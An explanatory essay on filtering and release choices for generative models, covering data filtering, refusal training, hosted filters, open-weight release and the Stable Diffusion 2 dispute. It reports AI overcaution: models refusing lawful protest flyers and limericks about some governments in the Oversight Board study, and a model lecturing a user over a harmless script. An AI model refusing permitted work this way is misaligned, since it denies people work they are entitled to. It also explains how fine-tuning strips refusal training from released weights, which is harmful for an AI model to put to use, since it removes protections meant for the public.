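# Filtering, staged release and open release of generative models: the "where do you stop?" argument and its alternatives

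## What a developer decides before releasing a generative model

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, code or biological sequences after training on many existing examples. ChatGPT and Claude run on models that write text and code, Midjourney makes pictures, and Evo 2 works with DNA. The organisation that trains a model, its developer, must decide two things before anyone outside can use it. The first is what to filter out, such as whether the model should be able to explain how to synthesise a nerve agent or draw a sexual image of a real person. The second is how widely to share the model, from a website the developer controls to a file anyone can download.

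Developers decide what to filter and how to release a model partly to limit downstream misuse, which is harmful use of the model after release by people other than its developer. The two decisions depend on each other because some filters work only while the model stays on the developer's servers. Critics of filtering often ask "where do you stop?", arguing that once a developer has removed one category of harm, nothing marks where removal should end.

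### From data to release

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, describes how developers make a model in a series of stages that overlap in practice. The developer first collects data, which for a large text model means an immense number of examples from across the internet. Staff and software remove duplicates, low-quality text and some harmful material.

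The main round of training, called pre-training, comes next. The model is a network of simple units arranged in layers, and each connection between two units has a numerical strength, called a weight. The weights start out random, so the model's output is noise. A text model learns by repeatedly guessing the next piece of a passage. The training program compares each guess with the actual text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights encode a good deal of grammar, French history and organic chemistry, although nobody can point to a single weight that stores a given fact. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

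This expensive training produces a file of numbers, called weights. The file is very large (Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights), but people can copy it like any other file. Anyone with the weights, standard code and enough computing power can run the model and change it.

The usual way to change a finished model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. As in the original training, the model's errors on the examples lead to small changes in its weights. Developers fine-tune to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that answers questions, and a hospital might fine-tune the assistant again on its radiological images. Fine-tuning costs far less than pre-training. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated with stronger models. Anyone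 who has the weights can fine-tune the model at the same low cost, including people whose plans the developer would never approve.

Last, the developer builds a product around the model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and content checks. Whether ChatGPT would answer a dangerous question depends on the whole system, including the parts outside the model weights.

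### Where a filter can sit

In the nerve agent example, the developer can remove chemistry papers and forum posts that describe the synthesis from the training data, so that the model never learns from them. This is called training-data filtering. It has to happen before training, which is the expensive part of the work, so a developer who later finds that the filter missed something or removed too much may have to pay for another round of training.

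Refusal training comes later. The developer leaves the data unchanged and fine-tunes the finished model to decline certain requests, typically by rewarding refusals and penalising compliance. This changes how the model responds to a question, but the information needed to answer it may still be in the weights, which is why users keep finding odd phrasings that still get the answer.

A hosted filter runs on the server, outside the model, and checks requests before the model receives them or outputs before the user does. For example, *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article from *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses automated systems to screen queries for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can close the accounts of people who send such queries. A developer can rewrite a hosted filter at any time without changing the model.

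All three methods can over-block, meaning they remove or refuse harmless material because it resembles harmful material. A crude data filter that drops every page about anthrax also drops advice to cattle farmers. Hosted filters make the same mistake. Hugging Face, which runs a large library of downloadable models, tried to analyse a break-in by OpenAI's software agents in July 2026. Its questions set off the security filters of closed models, so it used an open model instead.

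The methods differ most once somebody else holds the weights. A hosted filter stays on the developer's server, so it no longer applies. Refusal training remains in the weights, but the holder can reverse it by fine-tuning the model on examples in which it complies, without teaching it any new chemistry. Training-data filtering is harder to undo because the holder must find the missing material and train the model on it, which takes more effort and some idea of what to look for. Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives when someone with the weights retrains or edits the model. Data filtering is more tamper-resistant than defences added after training, by a factor of ten in one result that Bengio and colleagues cite, though it is not permanent either.

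A developer who plans to keep the weights private can use all three methods and fix them as problems appear, but one who plans to publish the weights must build the filtering into them beforehand. Moonshot's latest model is a recent example. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the launch announcement frankly described how the company measured the model's ability to write working exploits (code that uses a software flaw to break into a system) and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights.

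### Who gets the model

Developers have three broad choices about access.

| Release choice | Who gets what | What the developer can still see | What the developer can still change or withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Users send requests to the developer's servers through a website, an app or a programming interface. Nobody outside gets the weights. | Requests and outputs, as far as it monitors them | Filters, the model itself, individual accounts, the whole service |
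| Staged release | A small group gets access first, then larger groups, with a decision before each widening | Whatever the current form of access allows | The next step, which it can delay or cancel. It can reverse earlier steps only if they did not hand out the weights. |
| Open release | Anyone can download the weights | Download counts and whatever users choose to publish | Future versions only. It cannot recall copies or force anyone to update. |

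Release options are less distinct in practice than the table's rows suggest. Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access, from models that nobody outside the company can use to models whose weights, data and code are all free to use. For instance, a service that lets customers fine-tune a model on the developer's servers without receiving the weights falls between hosted access and open release. Journalists and companies often call any downloadable model "open source". Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, keeps that term for models whose developers publish the training data and code along with the weights, and uses "open weights" where anyone can download and run the trained weights. By these definitions, most well-known downloadable models are open-weight rather than open source. The distinction matters little for misuse, because the weights alone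 are enough to run and retrain a model.

A staged release can end in hosted access or in open release. Anthropic began one with Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to build sophisticated exploits without human help. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) explain in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the company limited access to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything comparable. Google DeepMind moved faster with Gemini 4 Argon, releasing it to partners on 30 September 2026 and to the public on 13 October. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a borderline case. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* on 23 October that the model was available on Moonshot's servers and that the company had promised the weights by 4 November. Moonshot released them that day. Fixing the date in advance left the company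 little room to make a decision along the way, so this looks more like an open release with a short delay than a staged release.

The entry "cannot recall copies" in the last row of the table needs qualification. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a real barrier to casual misuse. It does little against a determined person, who can use a copy that someone saved or posted elsewhere. A developer can fix a flaw in a model it hosts itself once for all users, but a flaw in a downloaded copy remains until the copy's owner replaces it.

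There are still substantial reasons to publish a model's weights. Researchers can examine an open-weight model closely and find faults that the developer missed. A clinic can run one on its own machines and keep patient records in the building. Groups that could never afford to train a leading model can adapt an existing one, for example to a minority language with little commercial appeal.

### Dual use, misuse and marginal risk

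Something is dual-use if it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. For example, anyone who cleans a bathroom should know not to mix bleach with ammonia-based cleaners because the mixture gives off toxic gas, but a malicious person could use the same warning to make the gas. A developer cannot remove the harmful use without also removing the warning. Much of what people want from generative models is dual-use, programming above all, since finding a vulnerability in software is the first step both to fixing it and to exploiting it.

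Fraud is one example of downstream misuse. A developer releases a text model that people use to draft letters, and a swindler uses it to write to pensioners, posing as a grandchild who has lost a wallet abroad and needs money by tonight. The model has worked as designed, and the developer's only part in the scheme was making it available. A developer that hosts the model itself has a chance of noticing that one account has produced four hundred such letters.

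Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. A model that can explain how to pick a cheap padlock adds almost no marginal risk, however alarming its output looks, because library books and online videos explain it too. A model that could use the feed from a burglar's phone camera to correct each movement of the pick would add more. Considering marginal risk keeps developers from treating every unpleasant output as a new danger. But Bengio and colleagues point out that small additions can accumulate. If each developer compares its release with the previous developer's, every step may look acceptable while the total risk rises substantially.

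### How far open models trail closed ones

Marginal risk depends on what is already available, and for a developer in late 2026 that includes some very capable open-weight models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index of benchmark results. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model arrives, and Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out. The measure also excludes unreleased models, so open-weight models are probably further behind the strongest models in existence.

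The gap looks wider in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, Lee and Barry found that the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160, compared with 157 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March, and 162 for GPT-5.5, released in April. They add that some models' scores rest on only a few tests. Part of the difference from Raschka's figure for Kimi comes from the date used to measure the lag. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, so its lag behind the April models was closer to four months at release. That fits with *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in which the British government's AI Security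 Institute (AISI) compared release dates for two slightly older open models and found lags of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

A company that keeps a dangerous ability behind hosted access can therefore expect an open-weight model to match it within months, which gives defenders about that long to prepare. The developer of that open-weight model cannot reverse its release, because no hosted filter can block the ability once the weights are public.

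## The "where do you stop?" argument and the replies to it

In November 2022 the London company Stability AI released version 2 of Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written descriptions. Anyone could download its weights, as with the first version three months earlier. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* promised larger and better pictures and mentioned in passing that the company had filtered adult content out of the training images. Many users cared more about the filter than the better pictures, and some called it censorship.

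### The Stable Diffusion 2 dispute

The training images came from LAION-5B, a public collection of billions of captioned pictures from the web. LAION, the group that compiled it, had built a detector that scores each picture from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be unsafe, which mostly means pornographic. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, Stability AI dropped pictures that scored above 0.1, a cut-off that Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* describes as conservative. This excluded pictures that were probably harmless, such as those that scored 0.15.

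Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, explained the decision on the chat service Discord by writing that you "can't have kids & nsfw in an open model", according to The Verge's *Stable Diffusion made copying artists and generating porn harder* (2022). (NSFW, "not safe for work", means nudity and pornography.) A model trained on images of children and images of sex can combine the two, even if its training data contained no images of child abuse. Stability AI was giving the weights away, so it could not block such requests. Mostaque reasoned that either the children or the pornography had to be removed from the data, and he removed the pornography.

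Users quickly complained. One wrote on Reddit that the choice "should be in the hands of the end user". Artnet News' *A Top A.I. Art Generator's Latest Version Prohibits Mimicking Work* quotes another asking what had happened to the model "being a snapshot of the internet". In The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, a moderator of Unstable Diffusion, a community that makes pornographic images with the model, compared it to a paintbrush. The moderator argued that nobody restricts what a brush can draw, so nobody should restrict the tools that the next generation of artists will use.

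Version 2 also made it harder to imitate particular artists or produce photorealistic celebrities. Many users had been adding "in the style of Greg Rutkowski", a fantasy artist, to almost any request because it made the picture look better, but the phrase no longer produced anything much like his work. Many people assumed that Stability AI had removed the artists' work along with the nudes. Mostaque denied this and told users that the company had replaced the text encoder, which turns the words of a request into numbers that steer the image. The old encoder came from OpenAI, whose undisclosed training data had evidently included a lot of celebrities and artists. The new one was trained on LAION's data, which had far fewer.

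Other accounts differ from Mostaque's. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected* asserts that the company removed famous artists' names from the captions but kept their pictures, while Artnet News thought it had disabled requests that name an artist. Mostaque's version seems the most likely, since the company had announced the new encoder and outsiders could inspect the data behind it. But he did not answer when The Verge asked whether the company was trying to avoid lawsuits, and Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*, called that a reasonable assumption. The loss of Rutkowski may have been an accident that also suited the company legally.

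Two weeks later Stability AI loosened the filter. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the company conceded that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get decent pictures of people. The detector was meant to catch pornography, but it had also removed many ordinary pictures of people. For version 2.1 the company moved the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.98 and trained the base model for another 220,000 steps, on top of the 1.4 million already completed. It said that the new setting still removed adult content, but a cut-off of 0.98 removes only pictures that the detector scored as near-certain to be adult.

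### The argument in steps

People in the dispute mostly made one piece of the argument at a time. Put together, it goes like this:

1. A developer filters out a category of material, such as pornography, because people could use it to do harm.
2. People could use a great deal of other material to do harm, and nothing marks the point where filtering should end.
3. If nothing marks that point, a developer that filters the first category will have to filter the next one, and the one after that.
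4. A model that has gone through all this filtering would be useless, or an instrument of censorship.

Conclusion: the developer should not filter the first category.

The phrase "nothing marks the point" is ambiguous. It could mean that the categories do not differ in any way that matters, that they differ but have no sharp boundary between them, that nothing will stop the process once a company has begun it, or that nobody has the right to decide where the point is. The meaning of "will have to" in premise 3 changes with the reading, from a demand for consistency to a prediction about how companies behave. People arguing on Reddit move between these meanings without noticing, and a good answer to one can look like a failure to answer another.

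### Whether the categories differ

If the claim is that no principled difference separates pornography from, say, battle scenes or rude poems about a president, Mostaque offered one. He objected to pornography in the data because the model could combine it with pictures of children, and because nobody could block the result once the weights were public. That reason doesn't apply to battle scenes or rude poems, or even to pornography in every model. A reader commenting under the Algorithmic Bridge article pointed out that Midjourney can risk training on nudes because it keeps its image model on its own servers, where it can block requests. Mostaque also complained that none of his critics could explain why it would make sense to publish a model with both pornography and pictures of children in its data.

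His reason departs from a simpler rule he had given users earlier that autumn. In imaginAIry's *Q&A with Emad Mostaque*, an edited transcript of the session, he says "if it's legal, then it should be allowed". Pornography with adults is legal in Britain and the United States. By November, the company had gone from a rule against illegal material to removing legal material that could help somebody make something illegal. A critic can extend this reasoning to photographs of real people, which are also legal. A model can combine them with nudes to make fake pornography of somebody's former girlfriend, or with a police uniform to make false news. If every combination that could end in harm justifies a filter, very little material will be left.

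The possibility of harm is not enough by itself to justify filtering. Sexual images of children are among the gravest harms an image model can produce, and they have no legitimate use. Pictures of ordinary faces have a great many legitimate uses, and an image model is hardly worth having without them, as users of version 2.0 found. Severity, marginal risk and the legitimate uses lost to over-blocking are all matters of degree, but the differences can be very large, and a developer can act on them consistently.

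The demand for a principled difference also applies to a developer that filters nothing, which needs a reason to leave in the worst material. If no category differs from any other, a reason to include one is a reason to include them all, and hardly anybody believes that. Mercury's *Emad Mostaque, unleashing AI* (2022) reports that Unstable Diffusion was raising money to train a model on 75 million explicit images but would still exclude children. Mostaque had told users to remove either the children or the pornography, and Unstable Diffusion chose to remove the children.

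### Where the boundary is blurred

Someone might grant all this and still object that there are no clear boundaries between the categories. Between a hard-core photograph and a passport picture there are lingerie advertisements, Renaissance nudes, breastfeeding leaflets and beach holidays. No single step in that series looks big enough to justify banning what is on one side and permitting what is on the other.

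Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for a heap. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and taking away one grain never turns a heap into something that is not a heap. Applying the second claim 9,999 times leads to the conclusion that a single grain is a heap. That conclusion is false, so something must be wrong with the claim about single grains, though philosophers disagree about what. Timothy Williamson, in *Vagueness* (1994), argues that there is an exact number at which the heap stops being one, and that we cannot know it. Kit Fine, in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), starts from the idea that the line could acceptably be drawn in many places. Some single grain makes the difference in each case, so it is false that no grain ever does, even though no particular grain makes the difference in every case. Others think that being a heap is a matter of degree,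 so each removal makes "this is a heap" very slightly less true, and thousands of these slight losses add up.

All of these theories accept that some cases are clear. The hard-core photograph is pornography and the passport picture is not, however many borderline pictures lie between them. Edmund Burke made the same point about politics in 1770, when he wrote that people can tell light from darkness well enough although nobody can draw a line between day and night.

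When a decision has to fall somewhere in a blurred region, people usually pick a point. Elections need a minimum voting age, for example, even though nobody becomes wiser overnight on turning eighteen. Stability AI used LAION's detector to set a similar cut-off for nudity. I doubt that anyone could justify choosing 0.10 over 0.11, but the company soon had a strong reason to prefer a much higher number to either. Any cut-off removes some harmless pictures and keeps some harmful ones, and moving it reduces one kind of mistake while increasing the other. How many harmless pictures it is acceptable to lose depends on what the filter is for.

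People have a legitimate grievance when a filter blocks their harmless requests. Jim Rutt, an American podcaster, was building a tool to help write film scripts and asked an OpenAI model to make one of the characters more neurotic. According to The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 087*, a 2023 conversation, the model responded with a lecture about stereotyping people on the basis of their mental health. Over-blocking like this is a good reason to move the cut-off or to examine requests near it more carefully. It would be a reason to remove the cut-off only if such mistakes did more harm than the filter prevents.

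### Whether one filter causes the next

The argument can also be a prediction about where a first step will lead. Frederick Schauer, a legal scholar, noted in *Slippery Slopes* (1985) that people who argue this way concede that the first step is harmless enough on its own, and object to what will follow from it. So they need to explain how the first step would lead there.

Eugene Volokh, another American law professor, collected such accounts in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). For Volokh there is a slippery slope whenever one decision, which you might welcome, makes it materially more likely that other people will later take a decision you oppose. He thinks this happens fairly often, and he describes several ways it can happen:

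- The first decision can make the second one cheaper. A city that would never pay for a network of recording cameras may put up cameras that only show live pictures, and later find that recording costs little extra.
- People who care about equal treatment may support the second decision because refusing it now looks unfair.
- Some people take the existence of a rule as evidence that the rule is sound, and become readier to accept the next one.
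- Each step may be so small that nobody thinks it worth a fight.

All of these mechanisms could operate inside an AI company. Once engineers have built software to score and remove one category, removing a second mostly requires a new detector. A group that wants its own category removed can point to the first and ask why it deserves less. Staff and users may come to see refusals as normal. But these mechanisms may not have operated in practice, and it also matters how strong the prediction is.

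Let *b* be the good that the first filter does, minus the loss of the harmless material it removes, and let *c* be the loss if filtering ends in a model that nobody should want. If the first filter raises the probability of that ending by *p*, the slope is a reason against it only when *p* × *c* is greater than *b*. If *c* is twenty times as large as *b*, the filter has to make the bad ending more than five percentage points more likely. A long slide is also less probable than any of its steps. If five steps lead from pornography to political satire, and each has an 80% chance once the one before has happened, the chance of going all the way is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. At 50% a step, it is about 3%. The value of *p* is this chance minus the chance that the company would have ended up there without the first filter. These numbers are illustrative, but anybody who uses the argument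 is committed to estimates of this kind.

Stability AI's history gives a small test of whether one filter leads to others. Smith (2023), in *OpenAI's actions 'fundamentally wrong', says Stability AI's Emad Mostaque*, reports that in January 2023, after removing nudes from the training data for version 2, the company was planning to let artists withdraw their work from the data for the next version. But the transcript of Mostaque's session with users, from before version 2, already mentions a plan to let artists opt in or out. Artists objected to the copying of their styles, and would have done so even if the company had never removed nudes. Politicians were also pressing the company. In the same session, Mostaque complained that Anna Eshoo, a member of the US Congress, wanted the government to treat models like his as dual-use technology. The outside pressure was real, but it seems to have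 begun independently of the first filter.

The nudity filter, meanwhile, got weaker. Customers push back when a filter blocks too much. The "where do you stop?" argument tends to leave out this pressure, though the pressure works badly when few people lose something or when they cannot tell that they have lost it.

Open release also limits how much a developer's filtering can take away from users. Version 1 of Stable Diffusion remained available, and users told one another not to panic because somebody would soon train the nudity back into version 2. Mostaque encouraged this, calling the model a pizza base to which people could add whatever toppings they liked. The Algorithmic Bridge was less confident that users could restore the artists' styles, since retraining an encoder is expensive. The slippery slope is therefore least worrying for openly released models, the kind that Stability AI's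 users were angry about, and more worrying for hosted services, whose users have no older copy to go back to.

### Who has the right to choose

Much of the anger was about who decides. In *Uncensored Models*, Eric Hartford, who publishes language models without refusal training, treats this as a matter of property rights. He writes, "It's my computer, it should do what I want," and compares a model to a toaster, a car, a lighter and a knife, which all do what their owner wants. Rutt asked, in much ruder words, why OpenAI's employees should tell him what to do with technology. His guest Shivanshu Purohit, who worked at Stability AI and at EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, agreed. He thought a company can tilt a model's politics through the instructions it gives to the people who write the training examples.

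Training data reflects people's choices even without a nudity filter. Mostaque recalled that the early Stable Diffusion model, trained on the internet as it was, tended to draw women topless when users asked for anything artistic, which was not what they wanted. According to the model card, most of the captions were in English, and the model often treats white and Western culture as the default. Stability AI had also removed pictures that scored below a certain threshold for beauty. This filter on taste presumably excluded much of the internet, but the protests were about the removal of nudity. A developer that leaves the data alone is still making a choice about values, possibly the right one, because it accepts the preferences of whoever posted the pictures and wrote the captions.

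Hartford's property analogy is a decent argument for letting people modify a model they have downloaded, which Stability AI did, but it doesn't entitle them to choose what the company puts in the model before release. Someone who owns a knife may sharpen it, but the shop doesn't have to sell them a sharper one. "Let the user decide" also gives no say to other people affected. If a user makes fake pornography of a neighbour, the neighbour has more at stake than either the user or the company.

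Hartford also makes the more practical argument that anyone who wants to put their own limits on a model needs to start from one without limits. Mostaque's pizza base analogy leads to the opposite conclusion. He thought that removing something from a trained model is difficult and adding something is easy, so a base for everyone should have less in it. Although Purohit dislikes OpenAI's restrictions, he also told Rutt that an actual product needs some guardrails.

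The remaining complaint is about power and secrecy. Mostaque made the point well when he attacked OpenAI for shutting out whole countries, including Ukraine. He told Smith that if OpenAI were the only company with an image model, an entire nation would have no access to these tools. OpenAI replied that conditions in some countries made it difficult to offer access in a way consistent with its mission. A private company's filter matters more when people have no alternative, and more still when they cannot find out what it blocks. Stability AI published its cut-off, but most companies publish nothing so exact about what their language models refuse.

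### Refusals that nobody announced

The best evidence for the critics comes from those language models. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (July 2026) described a large test of whether models criticise some governments less readily than others. The Board is an independent body that rules on what Facebook and Instagram should allow. Meta funds it through a trust and made one of the models tested, but had no part in the research.

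The researchers picked five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or hardly use them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In each they chose four targets, such as a named leader or the government in general. In March 2026 they tested ten models from six companies with seven requests about each target. They sent each request to each model five times, for a total of 14,000 attempts, of which 13,524 got a response. Two of the seven requests were for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, and two asked the model to justify violence or write a satirical poem about it. The researchers wrote in English from an Australian internet address and switched off the cloud companies' optional safety filters,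 so they mostly measured the models' own behaviour. Software sorted the responses into refusals and fulfilled requests, and agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a test sample.

For flyers and limericks, the models refused 14% of requests about the permissive places and 34% of requests about the restrictive ones. Based on these raw percentages, the odds of a refusal were about three times higher for the restrictive group. In the Board's statistical analysis, which accounts for differences between models, places and targets, they were 8.6 times higher, with a confidence interval from 2.75 to 27. The interval is wide partly because there were only ten places. There was no such gap for opinions, where the models refused 41% of the time in both groups, or for violence, where they refused 94% and 92%.

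Claude Sonnet 4 declined all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, at least once on the grounds that it could not criticise any political leader. Yet it produced all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king, which does not apply in Australia. The Board warns that a model's stated reason is a poor guide to the actual cause, and here the models plainly did not apply their stated reasons as general rules.

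This closely resembles what the critics predicted: companies teach models to decline dangerous requests, and the models end up declining to help with a lawful protest. But the study does not show that the first led to the second. It compares countries at a single time, so it cannot show whether a filter grew over time, and the Board says that it cannot tell what caused the pattern. The models may have picked up associations from their training text. Refusal training may have spread to requests that only resemble its intended targets, or a company may have been wary of a government. The pattern may also reflect concern for the user's safety. When models advised against protesting in the restrictive places, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for the permissive ones.

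The results for Taiwan make the simplest explanation, that models copy local law, harder to believe. Taiwan protects political speech, yet Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwanese targets, compared with 47.5% for the other four permissive places. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% for Taiwan and 7.5% for the other four. I suspect these models treat anything close to a dispute with China as sensitive, but the Board did not test that.

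If refusal training is the cause, this is a kind of slippery slope that Volokh did not describe. His mechanisms all depend on people making a second decision, but this could happen without anyone deciding anything about protest flyers. A model learns from examples of what to refuse and extends them to similar-looking cases, and the company may not find out until somebody tests it. That makes the critics' worry more serious in one way, because there is no second decision for anyone to oppose.

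The differences between the models point the other way.

| Model | Refused critical material, permissive places | Refused critical material, restrictive places | Refused violent material, all places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% | over 97% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% | 91% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% | over 97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 72% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% | 73% |

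(These are the figures in the Board's main text. Its separate breakdown for Taiwan disagrees for several models, apparently because some rows carry the wrong names.)

If premise 3 were right, a model that refuses one kind of request would go on to refuse others. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused most requests involving violence but none for a critical flyer or limerick. GPT-5.2 refused some of the political requests, but about equally often for restrictive and permissive countries. So a developer can have a model refuse one kind of request without it going on to refuse others, at least on these seven questions. Grok refused 89% of the requests involving violence in restrictive countries, compared with 61% for permissive ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since March, and their figures may differ.

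Some people want governments to police this. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, notes that in the same month the US Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy against companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers. Calvert thinks that the Commission's worry is speculative but that the Board has found a real problem. Asking one government to protect users from the influence of others is somewhat awkward, because it could become a source of the same pressure. More modestly, the Board wants companies to publish how they respond to government demands and to tell users when a law or company policy is the reason for a refusal.

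A developer can also look for the problem before release by applying the Board's method to its own filter. It would write requests that fall just outside the category it means to block, vary one detail at a time, and count the refusals. If a filter against bomb-making also blocks questions about fireworks, or a filter against threats also blocks limericks about the King of Thailand, the developer can correct it.

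## Choosing which categories to filter

A developer can answer "where do you stop?" by choosing a stopping rule before building the first filter. Under one workable rule, the developer considers whether the material is illegal to hold, how severe and irreversible its harm could be, whether a filter can separate it from useful knowledge, whether it is scarce elsewhere, and whether two reviewers using the same definition would agree on what that definition covers.

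The developer must remove material that is illegal to hold. It removes other material only if the harm is severe and none of the other tests gives a strong reason to keep it. Each new category must qualify on its own, so a company's decision to filter information about nerve agents does not justify filtering rude poems.

### The five tests

The legality test comes first because it leaves the developer little choice. In Britain, the United States and most other countries, possessing sexual images of children is a crime, and a company that copies them into its training data possesses them, even if it does so by accident. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found links to suspected abuse images in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion.

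But the law is a poor guide to most other material. American shops openly sell *The Anarchist Cookbook*, a 1971 book with recipes for explosives, while British prosecutors have charged people for owning it. Papers on how viruses spread are far more dangerous if misused, yet almost anyone may own them. A developer that obeyed every country's law on possession would also have to remove whatever the least tolerant government bans.

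Severity matters because every filter removes some harmless material, and only a serious harm justifies losing much of it. Irreversibility matters because a developer can correct some mistakes but not others. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. Outside testers found that the April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the old version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month.

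The severity test is hard to apply because the worst harms are also the hardest to estimate. Suppose a model could help somebody start a pandemic that kills ten million people. If releasing the model raises the chance of that by one in a million, the expected number of deaths is ten, but if it raises the chance by one in a thousand, the number is ten thousand. Nobody can currently tell these two cases apart with much confidence, and an imaginative person can link almost any subject to a catastrophe.

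The separability test concerns what else a filter removes along with its target. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing the data for a whole field of science or engineering can build a durable safeguard into a model, while removing data on niche scientific topics or simpler tendencies, such as toxic language, does not. They leave open whether filtering can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. A narrow filter does less harm to legitimate users, but the evidence so far favours broad ones.

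Scarcity matters because removing something that is in every library prevents little harm, and anybody who downloads the model can find the material needed to train it back in, though the training may be expensive. But material can be public and still scarce in practice. If the steps of a procedure are scattered over fifty papers in four languages, most people will never put them together, but a model trained on all fifty might. A judgment that material is scarce also goes out of date whenever another company releases a model that has the same knowledge.

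Finally, reviewers need to agree because a category that nobody can apply consistently is likely to grow. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the reviewers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

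Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, asked two linguistics students whether they would remove each of 500 sentences from a training set. The students agreed on 85% of them, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 72%, which is high because both students wanted to keep most of the sentences. *ConceptGuard* (2026), which tests methods for removing knowledge from trained models, reports a kappa of 0.81 for a more specific task. Two graduate students, one in computer science and one in cybersecurity, decided whether each of about 1,000 concepts was dual-use, as opposed to inherently harmful or too narrow.

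The comparison is suggestive but unfair, because the linguistics students had to weigh the harm of keeping a sentence against the harm of removing it, with no fixed definition of harm, and the researchers had deliberately picked many sentences on which automated systems disagreed. Still, a precise guideline probably explains some of the gap.

Biology shows how hard it is to define a category clearly. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some scientists who want tighter rules fear that the new American policy's vague wording will confuse researchers about which studies the government will support. Agreement about what belongs in a category also doesn't prove that the category is a good one, since two censors with a list of banned names would agree almost every time.

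### Four candidates

| Test | Child sexual abuse images | Specialist knowledge for biological weapons | Adult nudity | Living artists' styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it illegal to hold? | Yes, in most countries | Mostly no | No, in most countries | No. Copyright covers particular works, not styles |
| Is the harm severe and irreversible? | Yes | Yes. It could kill a great many people | Sometimes, as in fake pornography of real people | Artists lose income and credit, which money can partly repair |
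| Can a filter separate it from useful knowledge? | Yes | Partly. Weapons protocols are easier to separate than general virology | Mostly, though a strict filter also removes ordinary pictures of people | Poorly. Imitators' pictures teach the style too |
| Is it scarce elsewhere? | The law settles the matter first | Partly. Much is in print, but new experimental data is costly to produce | No | No |
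| Do reviewers agree? | Usually, with doubts about some ages and drawings | On weapons protocols, less so on ordinary virology papers | On hard-core pornography, less so on art | On who made a picture, not on what counts as a style |
| Verdict | Remove it | Remove a narrow core. How much virology to remove with it is disputed | Depends on values and on how the developer releases the model | Depends on values. Consent and payment matter more than misuse |

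The case for filtering out child abuse images and the core of biological weapons knowledge is firm, and people with very different politics can accept it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, names these two categories when it suggests that developers share filters, since no developer gains from having such content in its data. Sharing would save work and remove the temptation to skip filtering, but a mistake in a shared filter would affect every model that relied on it.

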